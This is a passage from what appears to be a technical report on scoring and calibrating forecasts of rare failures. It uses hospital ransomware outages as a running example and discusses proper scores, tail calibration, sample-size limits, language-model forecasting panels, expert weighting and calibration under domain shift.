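The interval is the range of expected counts compatible with six observed outages. The lower forecasts were almost certainly too low because the interval excludes 1, but we cannot conclude that the higher forecasts were too high, since it includes 11. The evaluator should calculate such intervals from the binomial distribution, as Serafini and colleagues do, because the usual normal approximation is unreliable for small probabilities. Forecasts of exactly zero cannot be placed on a logarithmic scale and need a separate row.

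The ratio of the observed count to the expected count summarises each row. It is 6 for the lower forecasts and 0.55 for the higher ones, but 1 for all the hospitals together, so an evaluator who reported only the overall ratio would miss the miscalibration in both groups.

### Judging forecasts by the disasters that happened

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. If evaluators look only at the disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and even the most skilful forecasters will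 look bad.

Suppose an evaluator scores only the hospitals that had an outage. The outcome is 1 in every case, so for a forecast probability f, the Brier score is (1 − f)² and the log score is −ln f. Both are best when f = 1. A forecaster who gives every hospital a probability of 1 therefore gets a perfect score, while one who correctly gives each a probability of 0.01 gets nearly the worst possible Brier score.

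A milder version of the mistake is to keep all the cases but give the failures more weight because they matter more. If each failure counts w times, the expected Brier score becomes

w × p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is lowest at

f = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and w = 100, the best forecast is 0.50. The same formula holds for the log score. Lerch and colleagues cite a general 2011 proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

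The effect is strong even when forecasters predict a quantity, such as the length of an outage. Evaluators often score these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome will exceed each possible threshold. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the signal and the size of the noise, while the second forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

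| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution only | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scored worst by far over all the cases but best on the highest 5% of outcomes. When the noise was small compared with the signal, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. The dilemma therefore arises mainly when events are hard to predict, as most rare failures probably are.

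Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as in the previous table's bins. They can also select by something known beforehand, such as whether a hospital's servers were out of date.

### Threshold-weighted scores and tail calibration

The last column of the table above shows one remedy, a threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps every case but gives some thresholds more weight than others. In the table's version, Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64, a level that 5% of outcomes exceed. The score is proper because the weights do not depend on what happened. For hospitals, an evaluator could average the Brier scores for two questions, whether an outage will last more than a day and whether it will last more than a week. A hospital without an outage would still count, with "no" as the answer to both.

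Weighting lets an evaluator see which forecasts do better where it matters, but it does not add evidence about rare events. Lerch and colleagues compared statistical tests for distinguishing a true normal distribution from a rival with more extreme outcomes. The sample was large enough to contain about five outcomes in the tail of interest. When the threshold was far out in the tail, tests that used the ordinary log score identified the true distribution more often than those that used weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this. When one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, so ignoring part of the data cannot help.

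A good weighted score still does not guarantee calibration for extreme events. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard called tail calibration. It requires that outcomes exceed a chosen threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and that the size of the excess also match the forecasts. Forecasts can be calibrated overall without being tail calibrated, and vice versa.

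Both conditions need checking because errors in one can hide errors in the other. Suppose a model's forecasts imply that 20 of 1,000 hospitals will have an outage of more than a day, and that half of those outages will last more than three days. Only 12 such outages occur, but 10 of them last more than three days. An evaluator who counted only outages of more than three days would expect 10, find 10 and conclude that the forecasts were good, even though the model overestimated how often outages happen and underestimated how long they last. Checking only the second condition would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, because that condition covers only cases above the threshold. Checking the first as well lets the evaluator detect a forecaster who predicts too many disasters.

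Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of weather model on British wind speeds. None of them, including the more flexible models, was tail calibrated for extreme winds. Training the models with an added penalty for tail miscalibration improved the forecasts of extreme winds but made overall calibration and accuracy worse. A calibration map for failure probabilities could involve a similar trade-off if it is too simple to fit both rare and common events. However, hospital analysts lack the long records that wind forecasters have.

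### Putting costs into the score

A threshold-weighted CRPS requires an outcome that varies in size. For a yes-or-no event, the evaluator can instead weight some decisions more heavily than others.

Suppose a hospital can pay for a precaution that would prevent an outage costing $2 million. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of an outage is higher than the decision threshold, which is the precaution's cost divided by $2 million. If the true probability is 0.012, the expected loss without the precaution is $24,000. The table shows how much the hospital would lose on average by following each of two wrong forecasts.

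| Cost of precaution | Threshold | Loss from a forecast of 0 | Loss from a forecast of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.01 | $4,000 | none |
| $50,000 | 0.025 | none | $26,000 |

A forecast p leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold t lies between p and the true probability q. The expected loss is then the distance between t and q, multiplied by the cost of the failure. Adding up these losses over all possible thresholds, with a weight ω(t) for how much each threshold matters, gives

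penalty = ∫ (t − q) ω(t) dt, from q to p.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a 2005 result that every smooth proper score for a yes-or-no event has a penalty of this form. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier penalty, (p − q)². The Brier score therefore puts 90% of its weight on thresholds above 0.10, where the precaution costs more than a tenth of the loss it prevents. Hospitals that protect themselves against a 1% risk mostly decide at far lower thresholds. The log score's weight, 1/[t(1 − t)], rises steeply as the threshold t approaches zero.

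Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, with the weight

ω(t) = (t + ε)^−α.

The parameter α sets how strongly the score emphasises low thresholds, and so how it treats underestimates compared with overestimates. At 1.5 it treats errors by the same factor almost equally. Higher values penalise underestimates more. For very small probabilities and a negligible ε, the relative penalties for a tenfold error are:

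| α | Similar score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | log | 1 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 4.8 | 1 |

So even the log score penalizes overestimating a rare event's probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. An evaluator who considers the underestimate worse would need an α above 1.5.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the forecast is zero. Without it, a forecast of zero would have an infinite penalty at α = 1.5 or 2, making any average that included it infinite. The size of the penalty depends on ε. With a true probability of 0.01 and α = 1.5, the penalty for a forecast of zero is about 20 times the penalty for a tenfold error if ε is 0.00001, and about 66 times if ε is 0.000001. Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings in their experiments were stable when they varied ε over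 four orders of magnitude, but an evaluator should still choose ε before seeing any results.

Their experiments estimated how often small language models would output a particular word or symbol when given random input. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The ranking of methods depended on α. With α = 1.5, their new method beat the strongest existing one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, the existing method scored better because it tended to overestimate, which avoided the heaviest penalties.

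Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates against probabilities that earlier researchers had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even these were uncertain at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would turn up only about four times. Forecasters of real events, such as hospital outages, have no such probabilities to score against, because they see only whether the event happened.

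The evaluator can still compute the basic loss from outcomes by setting q to 1 if the failure happened and to 0 if it did not. But Parulekar and Liu also weight each case by its true probability so that rarer events count equally, which requires knowing that probability. Weighting by the outcome would recreate the forecaster's dilemma. An evaluator could instead weight by a base rate known in advance.

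Emphasising low thresholds also makes the results noisier. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the penalty for a failure is about 16 after a forecast of 0.01 and about 59 after a forecast of 0.001, compared with log scores of 4.6 and 6.9. A few unexpected failures would therefore determine the ranking even more than they do under the log score.

### How much data it takes to tell two forecasts apart

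Serafini and colleagues calculated how often a proper score could distinguish two low probabilities. One forecast gave each of 10,000 areas on a map a 0.001 probability of an earthquake, and the other gave each area a third of that. Each area had one observation. They chose 0.001 because it was similar to the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the disaster there. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in score and declared a winner only if the interval excluded zero.

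| True probability | Score | No winner | Right winner | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.00033 | Brier | 85% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 0.00033 | Log | 85% | 15% | under 0.01% |

Even with 10,000 observations and a threefold difference between the forecasts, the most likely result was no winner, because few earthquakes were expected (about 10 if the first forecast was right and 3.3 if the second was). With the Brier score, the first forecast won only if there were more than 12 earthquakes, and with the log score, only if there were more than 11.

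The result depends mainly on the expected number of events, so it also applies to other rare failures. An analyst comparing probabilities of 0.012 and 0.004 for hospital outages, with records for about 830 hospitals over one year, would again expect 10 outages at the higher rate and would usually be unable to tell which probability was more accurate. By the same method, the analyst would need about 40 expected outages, or records for some 3,300 hospitals, to have a four-in-five chance of confirming the higher probability with the log score. An analyst can do this calculation before collecting any outcomes, and Serafini and colleagues recommend such checks.

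These figures assume that the cases are independent. Earthquakes cluster in time and space, as the researchers point out, and so do ransomware attacks. If one criminal group causes ten outages in a month, they provide much less evidence about the forecasts than ten unrelated outages would. Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold–Mariano test, which can allow for correlation between score differences.

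### More capable models and the upper tail

The choice of score can reverse whether a better model appears to forecast better or worse. In May 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, published *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They tested up to 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The models forecast each quantity as five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, which the researchers scored with the CRPS.

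The main test used simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which empires sometimes collapse. No model could have seen the results in its training data. The rank correlation between ability and accuracy, which is positive when more capable models forecast better, was 0.67 for the nearest forecasts. For the most distant, it was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so more capable models tended to do worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was 0.45.

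The different question formats do not explain the reversal. For the four quantities that often fell during the games, such as an empire's treasury, Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a single threshold. For the same forecasts, the correlation was then 0.50 with the Brier score but −0.50 with the CRPS. The Brier score at one threshold does not depend on how far a forecast extends above that threshold. If two models both give a 10% chance of an outage longer than a day, they get the same Brier score, even if one expects those outages to last two days and the other two months.

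The error was mainly in the 90th percentile. More capable models detected rapid growth and extrapolated it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when growth stopped. Their 10th percentiles changed little. In simulated epidemics with exponential growth followed by a decline, the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear and followed by a similar decline, it was 0.61. The problem therefore seems to come from accelerating growth combined with a sudden change, since a decline alone did not cause it.

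The strongest evidence from real data comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine. The team used every season with adequate records from 1928 to 1962, which gave 1,339 series from individual states and territories. The correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. It was also negative for COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such effect. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the effect for COVID-19 and made no difference for hyperinflation.

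Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had already reversed. Looking only at booms that ended favours forecasters who expect booms to end, which is a form of the forecaster's dilemma. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from these cases how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data and the game avoid this problem, but the long-range interval for each comes close to zero. The team also set reasoning models to minimal effort for the real data, but this probably didn't create the effect, because the effect in the game was stronger among models that reasoned normally.

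The study measured forecasts of quantities, and the capable models typically erred by predicting too much growth. It offers no direct evidence that they underestimate rare failures or misjudge the steps of a failure pathway. But it weakens the case for choosing a model by its Brier score on ordinary yes-or-no questions when the decision depends on how bad an outcome could be. Merrill and colleagues recommend also using a score that covers the whole distribution, or calculating the Brier score at several thresholds in the upper tail.

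## Calibrating when few or no failures have been observed

All the scores in the previous section need outcomes, but when failures are rare, the record may not contain any. The analyst can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose 300 comparable hospitals go a year without an outage. If each hospital independently has a probability p of an outage that year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% when p is 0.0099. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n cases without a failure, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free cases.

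A limit is not an estimate, because rates of 0.5% and 0.001% are both compatible with the same empty record. To estimate the rate, the analyst needs failures. The relative standard error of an observed rate is

√[(1 − p)/(np)],

which for rare events is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures. A relative standard error of 20% on a rate of 1% takes about 2,500 cases, with about 25 failures among them. Even then the 95% interval runs from about 0.65% to 1.5%. For a rate of 0.1%, the same precision takes about 25,000 cases.

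### Fitting a map to a thin record

Platt scaling estimates a slope and an intercept. If the analyst fixes the slope at 1, the intercept depends only on the overall number of failures, and 25 failures give it a standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds. The slope is harder to estimate because it depends on how the failures divide between low and high forecasts. In the previous section's example, 500 hospitals had a forecast of 0.002 and another 500 had 0.022, which implied 12 outages. If those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the correct slope would be 1, but a fitted slope would have a standard error of about 0.43 and could easily fall anywhere between 0.15 and 1.85. That range includes the AIA Forecaster's slope of 1.73, which changes low forecasts drastically. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 4,700 hospitals and 56 outages.

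When no failures have been observed, ordinary fitting pushes every corrected forecast toward zero, because the log score keeps improving as the intercept falls. Adding imaginary cases, as in the earlier formula for combining a model's estimate with data, prevents this, but the corrected probability then depends heavily on how many the analyst adds. If a model gave each of 300 hospitals a 0.012 probability of an outage and none had one, the corrected probability is 0.003 with 100 imaginary cases and 0.009 with 1,000. It may be more honest to report a range. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for AI systems that reports bands of risk and the assumptions behind them instead of single probabilities taken from failure records.

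Related cases count for less than their number. If the 300 hospitals belong to 30 groups of ten that share a network and always fail together, the record contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. For weaker dependence, a common approximation divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 hospitals count as about 107, and the limit is about 2.8%. The analyst will usually have to guess the correlation, since a record without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster.

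### Frequent steps and near misses

One substitute for missing failures is to score the earlier steps of the pathway, which happen more often. At the hospital's step probabilities, 300 hospitals would produce these numbers in a year:

| Step | Cases that reach it | Expected events | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 300 | 90 | 9% |
| Spread to clinical systems | 90 | 36 | 13% |
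| Unusable backups | 36 | 3.6 | 50% |

Splitting the pathway into steps can make the estimate of its overall rate more precise if data on a late step are added from another source. It doesn't help if all the data come from the same hospitals, because multiplying the three observed frequencies gives the number of outages divided by the number of hospitals. With 900 tests of backups during simulated attacks, the third step's standard error would fall to about 10% and the whole pathway's to about 19%, which would otherwise take about 2,400 hospitals. This assumes that backups fail as often in the tests as in real intrusions. Routine tests would be unsuitable because, in the original example, only 2% of backups are unusable on an ordinary day.

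Fitting a calibration map to the early steps and applying it to the late ones is a riskier shortcut, because it assumes the model makes the same kind of error in both. But the model's training data might include a good deal about intrusions, which the press covers, and very little about how backups hold up afterwards.

Near misses are sequences that began and stopped short of failure. Engineers also speak of accident precursors, events that bring a failure closer. An analyst can count each one as a fraction of a failure:

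expected failures = Σ P(failure given precursor i).

If an intruder reached the clinical systems in 36 hospitals and every backup worked, the record has no outages, but at the model's 0.10 probability of backup failure, the near misses add up to 3.6 expected outages. Because the 0.10 comes from the model, this sum checks only how often hospitals get that close to an outage. The near misses also suggest that 0.10 is a little too high, because no failures in 36 cases puts the probability of backup failure below about 8% with 95% confidence. Both checks depend on consistent reporting, since a hospital that installs better monitoring will record more near misses without being in more danger.

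### Simulated failures

A simulation can generate as many cases as computing time allows, and a method called multilevel splitting can concentrate them where failures happen. The method starts with many cases, discards those that do not come close enough to failure, makes varied copies of the rest, then repeats this at a stricter level. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares that pass each level. In the ideal case, an event with a probability of one in a million is split into six levels, each passed by one case in ten. With 1,000 cases at each level, the relative standard error is about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million cases to reach the same precision.

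Parulekar and Liu tested a new version of this on small language models, using the models' internal activations instead of their input text. The method is unbiased in its ideal form, but theirs samples from a fitted approximation to the activations, so any mismatch between the approximation and the real activations introduces error into the estimate. An analyst who simulated hospitals would have the same problem, because the result would be the failure rate of the simulated hospitals, not the real ones.

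Another approach is to measure the failure rate in an altered model that fails often, then extrapolate to where failures are rare. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* proposes doing this with an interpolated language model, using a log-linear relation between the failure rate and the interpolation setting. The post warns that this relation is empirical and may not hold in other contexts.

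### Extrapolating from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the much larger number that a language model will receive in use. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the unwanted response, then use the ten highest to project the highest probability in a larger set. A query that gets an acceptable response once may get an unacceptable one if repeated often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticise current safety tests for ignoring this randomness.

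The projection uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001. The negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is about 0.0056 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.021 for the worst of 100,000.

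The tests covered up to three orders of magnitude. In one set of them, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query's probability to within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, underestimated it 72% of the time. A forecast within a factor of ten is more useful than assuming that an unseen failure cannot happen, but it is too coarse for choosing between precautions. The method also depends on which ten queries happen to have the highest probabilities, and the tests assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones. It is hard to apply to hospitals because it needs a probability for every case. Researchers can estimate a query's probability by repeating it 500 times, but they can't rerun a hospital's year to estimate how likely a failure was.

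One earlier correction for rare-event estimates needed the very probabilities it was meant to supply. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimation methods, and many of the estimates were zero, for which their score was infinite. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, they therefore adjusted every estimate x before scoring it:

corrected estimate = a × xᶜ + b.

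For small probabilities, the first term is almost the same as Platt scaling, with c as the slope and the logarithm of a as the intercept, while b raises estimates of zero to a positive number. Wu and Hilton chose the values of a, b and c that gave the best score against the known true probabilities, leaving out one case at a time. This is reasonable for comparing methods in an experiment, but Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody could fit the correction this way in practice, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

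### A Delphi panel of language models

Proxy outcomes avoid this circularity. The most complete example for risk estimates is Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi, named after the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s for questioning experts. In a Delphi study, experts independently give estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

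Scalable Delphi uses language models for all these roles. Typically, five panelists with different personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, receive the same evidence. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. Another model, the mediator, summarises the arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them or recommending a number, and the panelists then revise their estimates. The result is the mean or median of the revised estimates, depending on the quantity.

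In their proxy test on three cybersecurity benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the hidden rate. The test used a single round with five panelists, so it tests the averaged first estimates, not the discussion. The table gives errors in percentage points for the two frontier models they tested. Its last column gives the average error from guessing the mean of the other agents' rates.

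| Benchmark | Hidden rates | GPT-5.1: average error | ECE | Claude Opus 4.1: average error | ECE | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 16.7 |

These are good results, with calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 points. But on BountyBench and Cybench each rate comes from only 40 tasks, and in simulations a perfectly calibrated panel could have an ECE of around 4 points by chance. A moderately miscalibrated panel might therefore also have passed. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks per agent, so chance would produce an ECE of at most about 0.6 points. The models' errors there are small, but chance alone doesn't explain them.

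The panelists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals.

The estimates also depended on knowing which agents were being tested. The correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym with full information, but −0.22 and −0.40 when the names of agents and benchmarks were removed. Most of the gain came from the agents' names. The models had probably learned roughly how capable each agent was rather than memorised the results, since their errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the Cybench rates without any context. A model asked about a particular hospital may have no comparable information.

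### Comparison with three expert studies

Lorenz and Fritz also used their panels to repeat three studies of human experts. The first was the malware study by Murray and colleagues (2025), mentioned in the first section. In it, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

The second study, by Barrett and colleagues (2025), covered ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks. The panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. From a baseline of 10 attackers, the median estimate for the most capable AI was 30 among the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. The third study, from 2019, estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts'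 120, although the models could have seen the published study in training. Agreement was generally best near known baselines and worst in long extrapolations. Since the experts could also be wrong, none of these comparisons can establish calibration.

One disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording. The briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and the average payment among those who pay at $550,000. The human experts estimated the payment among those who pay, but four of the five panelists on each model started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, every panelist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Discussion had made the error worse in the original run, because the one Opus panelist with the intended reading identified its estimate as an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000.

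The same confusion can arise with step probabilities, because a model may estimate a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Its answers will then look miscalibrated. A calibration map fitted to them would partly correct for a badly worded question, and it would make the estimates worse once someone improved the wording.

Agreement among the panelists was also a poor guide to certainty. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points per task, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and disagreement between models.

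### From benchmark success rates to rare failures

The hidden success rates ran from 0% to 93%, but only 17 of the 73 were 5% or lower. Ten of those 17 came from sets of 40 tasks, and four of the ten were 0%. No successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so these cases could hardly show whether a panel that estimated 0.1% was more accurate than one that estimated 5%.

The other seven low rates, from CyberGym, are more precise and range from 4.8% down to 0.1%. A panel that guessed 3% for all seven would be off by only 1.3 percentage points on average, but its estimate for the lowest rate would be about 30 times too high. All seven guesses would also fall into the same ECE bin. A panel can therefore do well on average on these benchmarks and still estimate rare events very poorly. The panels' average error, about 5 percentage points, is four times the hospital pathway's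 probability of 0.012.

The panels also had an easier task than estimating the probability of a rare failure. They could usually place the hidden agent between others whose rates they had seen. On CyberGym, the largest deviation was in the highest bin, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown and the panel had to extrapolate. Rare failures require extrapolation at the low end of the scale, often with no similar rates to start from. Benchmark tasks are also fixed, whereas a hospital's staff may notice an intruder and respond.

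Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests as necessary conditions, so the method could pass them all and still be wrong. The results are encouraging for steps of moderate probability with good evidence about similar cases, but they provide little support for an estimate as low as 0.001.

### Weighting experts by their record

Analysts who rely on human experts have the same problem, and many use Roger Cooke's classical model. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known way of taking experts' performance into account, though a fairly demanding one. The experts estimate the unknown quantities and also answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst will be able to check. For each quantity they typically give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

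Each expert then gets two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that someone with perfectly accurate ranges would do at least as badly by chance. For example, such a person would miss seven or more of ten 90% ranges about once in 110,000 attempts. The other score, information, is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

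The classical model only weights the experts and does not change their numbers. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) avoid the word "calibration" because engineers take it to mean adjusting a reading.

On the same questions that set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. A fairer test uses questions that played no part in setting them. Clemen ran the first such test, and Lin and Cheng, Cooke himself, Flandoli and colleagues, and Eggstaff and colleagues followed with others. Colson and Cooke review these and add their own:

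| Researchers | Data | How they split the questions | Performance against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 studies | leave one out | better in 9, not significant |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 studies | leave one out | significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 studies | leave one out | no significant difference |
| Cooke | 13 panels | each half predicts the other | better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
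| Flandoli and colleagues | 5 datasets | about 30% for testing | generally more accurate |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 studies | every possible split | significantly better |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 later studies | 20% for testing | better in 26 |

If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable as 26 out of 33 would have a probability of about 0.001.

The dispute is mainly about leaving out one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts give a coin a 0.8 and a 0.2 probability of heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 0.50. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast gives that tail a probability of only 0.32. Each toss gets the same 0.32 when it is left out, so over ten tosses the likelihood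 falls to about a hundredth of what equal weights would give.

The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes an exactly even record. Averaged over all possible records of ten tosses, leaving one out gives the correct expected log score for weights based on nine. The classical model scores the questions as a set instead of adding up a score for each, so this does not settle the matter. Colson and Cooke's other objection seems stronger. With so few questions, removing one can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. They also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's values and those from the standard software.

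Their own test also has a weakness, because a study with ten questions leaves only two for testing, which is very few for judging accuracy. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the product of statistical accuracy and information, but not on accuracy alone. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, its accuracy was about three-quarters that of equal weighting, while its information was double. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, because accuracy scores within a single panel often vary by a factor of 10,000. For an analyst worried about rare failures, though, narrower ranges might not be worth the lost accuracy. In one study, called San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every size of split.

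An analyst could weight language models the same way, using questions about hospital incidents that happened after the models' training data ended. But like plain averaging, weighting cannot remove an error that all the models share.

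## Conditions under which a correction carries over

Suppose an analyst has fitted a calibration map to a language model's forecasts of computer outages at banks and wants to use it for hospitals, which have too few recorded outages for a map of their own. Of the banks that the model gave a probability of 0.20, 10% had an outage, so the map turns 0.20 into 0.10. The map is right for hospitals if 10% of the hospitals at 0.20 also have an outage, and if the two domains agree in the same way at every other raw probability r that the model gives to a hospital:

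P(outage given r, hospitals) = P(outage given r, banks).

A correction carries over between banks and hospitals as long as those given the same raw probability have outages equally often. Their outages can have quite different causes, and the model can give low probabilities to far more hospitals than banks. A correction can also fail within a single domain. One fitted to last year's hospitals will be wrong this year if hospitals at the same raw probability now have outages more often.

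### How the condition fails

Statisticians classify changes between a source and a target domain by what stays the same. In *label shift*, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift, only the base rate changes, while failures and non-failures each look the same as before. In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case is as likely to fail as before. In *concept shift*, the link between the evidence and the outcome changes.

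A correction fitted in one domain gives probabilities that are too high in a domain where failures are rarer. If 10% of banks but only 1% of hospitals have an outage in a year, the same warning signs raise the probability from a much lower starting point for a hospital.

A calibration map can fail under covariate shift, even though the risk of each kind of case is unchanged, because the map receives only the raw probability, which can be the same for cases with different risks. Suppose a model gives 0.05 to every organisation, although 2% of those that test their backups have an outage and 10% of those that don't. If half the organisations in the source domain test their backups, the map turns 0.05 into 0.06. If only a tenth do so in the target domain, the correct probability there is 0.092. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the general point that simplifying the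 evidence can destroy the covariate shift property.

Concept shift could occur if attackers found a way to erase backups that had passed every test, because a passed test would then be weaker evidence of safety than in the source domain. A new calibration map can correct the probabilities if the model still ranks the hospitals correctly, but no map that preserves the order of the forecasts can fix a wrong ranking.

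Rare failures are a further problem because their raw probabilities may lie outside the range on which the analyst fitted the map. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting system that limits its submitted probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, so the system's record contains no evidence about how to correct a forecast of 0.001.

Platt scaling returns a number for a forecast outside the fitted range by extending the fitted line. Suppose past forecasts between 0.10 and 0.90 are compatible with any slope from 1.0 to 1.4 and an intercept of zero. At 0.10, the corrected probability is between 0.044 and 0.10, a factor of 2.3. At 0.001, it is between 0.00006 and 0.001, a factor of 16. Isotonic regression has no line to extend, and if the analyst applies its lowest step to everything below the fitted range, 0.001 and 0.02 get the same corrected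 probability.

Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, measured how calibration deteriorates as conditions change. They used statistical models, not language models, to predict when a California wildfire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day, which happened in about 2% of their observations. The average calibration error rose from 0.0008 at the lowest temperatures to 0.029 at the highest. Some of that rise may only reflect how much more common extreme growth is in hot weather, since the absolute error can't be large when forecasts and frequencies are both close to zero. In simulations with known probabilities, the error was about five times as large for a very warm future climate as for a pre-industrial climate, which is closer to today's.

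Chou and colleagues recommend training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it does so easily, the two groups overlap little and the analyst should expect problems with the transfer. This check needs no outcome data, but a classifier could tell banks from hospitals by vocabulary alone. To check whether a calibration map can be borrowed, the analyst should therefore give the classifier only the raw probabilities and features that might affect the risk, such as the age of the servers.

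### Correcting for a changed base rate

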